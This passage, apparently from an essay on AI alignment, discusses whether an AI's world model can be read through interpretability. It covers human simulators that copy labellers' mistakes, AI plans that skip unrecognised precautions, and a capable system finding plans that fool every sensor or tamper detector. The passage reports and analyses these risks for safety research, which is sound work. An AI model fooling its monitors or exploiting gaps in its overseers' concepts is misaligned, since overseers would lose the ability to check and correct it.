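People can label only cases they understand, such as those in the first two rows, and the two reporters give the same answers on those cases. Training therefore doesn't favour the direct translator. If people sometimes label cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

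Whether the parts of the system's world model match human concepts affects which reporter is easier to learn. If "diamond" and "camera" are parts of the model, a direct translator has to do little more than look them up, whereas a human simulator has to model how people draw conclusions. If the translation is long and complicated, the human simulator could be simpler.

### The case for aiming at the world model

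Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that being able to read and edit only an AI's world model would probably be enough to align the AI with what people want. People usually care about the world rather than sensor readings, but trainers can reward only what they can measure. With a readable world model, they could define the measurement in terms of the object people care about, such as a diamond.

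Ruthenis describes several ways to use a concept found in a system's world model. Developers could train the existing system further until its goals point at the chosen concept. They could discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-making part on top of it, which would prevent the old goals from carrying over. Or they might eventually write the decision-making part by hand. The target could be human values (if the system has such a concept), corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction), or doing what the user means. Ruthenis considers the last almost certain to be available, because anyone who can read an alien world model must already know how to translate between its concepts and ours.

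The argument that researchers could read an AI's world model relies partly on natural abstractions and partly on how minds are organised. Many parts of a system, such as its planner and its habits, need to use the same world model, so the model should store its concepts in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could then read every concept at once. A habit needs consistent inputs and outputs, but its internals can be disorganised because no other part of the system has to use them.

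Current AI systems don't fit this picture well, as Ruthenis acknowledges. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave consistent answers about the tower but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis expects more capable systems to be better unified. An AI that plays chess and argues with people can keep separate models of the two activities until it does both with the same person at the same time. Then an angry reply may help it predict a careless move, which seems a good reason to connect the models. The connected models could still contain the duplicated mechanisms that Kumar and colleagues describe.

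### Goals, values and trees

Two systems with the same concepts can pursue opposite goals. One could use an accurate concept of pain to prevent pain, and the other to cause it. One commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects AI systems that predict people to represent human values explicitly, since treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. But the commenter sees little reason for the system's own values to resemble those human values. Developers who can read the system's concept of human values would therefore still need a reliable way to make the system pursue them. Ruthenis's proposal to replace the decision-making part is meant to address this problem, but it assumes that training can accurately aim the new part at the intended goal.

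A commenter on Ruthenis's essay raises a different difficulty, that a world model may contain several parts that roughly match one human concept. In Ruthenis's example of how this can happen, grouping people by country, profession or political movement each produces useful concepts, but nobody can recover "mathematician" from a list of nationalities. Which groupings a system keeps depends on its training. The commenter concludes that developers can't expect to find a good goal in just any finished AI. They would have to influence how it learns its world model.

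People also disagree about which human concepts will have a match. Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay is very optimistic about finding "chair" in a world model but very pessimistic about finding "human values". Many methods seem good enough for simple objects, but the usual proposal for values is to infer what people want from what they do, which leaves too many possibilities open.

A reply to Wentworth, apparently by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers a reason for the difference. According to the reply, an AI may well have a concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the environment that both it and people have to predict. But some concepts depend on the mind that uses them. For example, "easy to understand" refers to human effort, and an AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no such concept. On this view, values and corrigibility also depend on the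 mind that uses them.

Human minds are part of an AI's environment, and a system that predicts people well has to model what they find easy, painful or fair. This is a reason to expect its world model to include human concepts. The argument seems right for familiar situations but is less convincing for new ones. For example, people haven't settled whether copying a person's mind onto a computer and deleting the original counts as harm. Predicting people doesn't settle this either, so someone has to decide whether the concept of harm covers it.

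### Why a few unmatched concepts could matter most

Suppose 99% of a system's concepts match human ones, and a typical plan uses 50 of them. If the unmatched concepts are spread evenly, the chance that all 50 match is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Roughly two plans in five would then use at least one concept that people can't read.

The unmatched concepts may also affect the choice of plans far more often than their number suggests. Imagine that the system classes 1,000 plans for running a factory as safe. People would agree about 990 of them. The other ten skip a precaution that matters to people but isn't part of the system's concept of safety. If the system chose at random, it would pick one of these ten 1% of the time. But skipping the precaution saves money, so the ten are likely to be among the cheapest plans. A system told to find the cheapest safe plan could pick one of them every time.

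This problem would remain even if a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. Another comment on Ruthenis's essay lists three conditions for people to understand one of an AI's concepts: a natural abstraction must exist, the AI must have used enough capacity to learn it properly, and people must be able to grasp it. The commenter thinks common concepts like "tree" and "dog" probably meet all three. If each condition held for 90% of concepts, independently of the others, only about 73% would meet all three.

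Wentworth's essay considers a much more severe mismatch, in which human concepts can't be faithfully translated into the system's own. Developers couldn't give the system human values as a goal, and it couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If its goal were to keep people alive, that goal would refer to its own version of "people", and it might replace us with something that fits that version better. Interpretability would provide at best rough correlations with human concepts, which would fail in new situations. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at perhaps 10–20%.

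### What remains possible with alien parts

People can learn some of a system's concepts, as grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas about chess. Teaching people a few important concepts is a reasonable plan, but it would be hard for them to keep up with a system that has thousands of unfamiliar ones and keeps forming more.

Researchers can also name a part before they understand it. They could record what activates it, what changes when they edit it and which other parts it works with, then coin a word for it. If the part always became active before the vault system interfered with a camera, the guards could use it as an alarm without knowing what it stands for. But a familiar-sounding name could make people think they understand the part better than they do.

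Another option is to train systems whose parts are readable from the start. Concept bottlenecks are one attempt at this, although a concept's score can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes. One commenter on Ruthenis's essay proposes using AI tools to help people build a world model they understand, then discarding the tools and training a new system whose only knowledge of the world comes from that model. Another commenter suggests requiring an AI agent to keep its world model in ordinary language, equations and code. Only the knowledge inside the agent's language model would then be hard to inspect, but that could be a large share of the agent's knowledge.

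If none of this works, people have to rely on testing the system's behavior, limiting what it can affect and adding independent sensors. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor.

Internal measurements can still help when nobody understands the system's concepts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. A detector trained on labelled cases of tampering fits this approach, because it can work on a representation people don't understand, as long as some simple rule separates the cases. It may fail when a system finds a way of tampering that produces different internal activity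 from the labelled cases.
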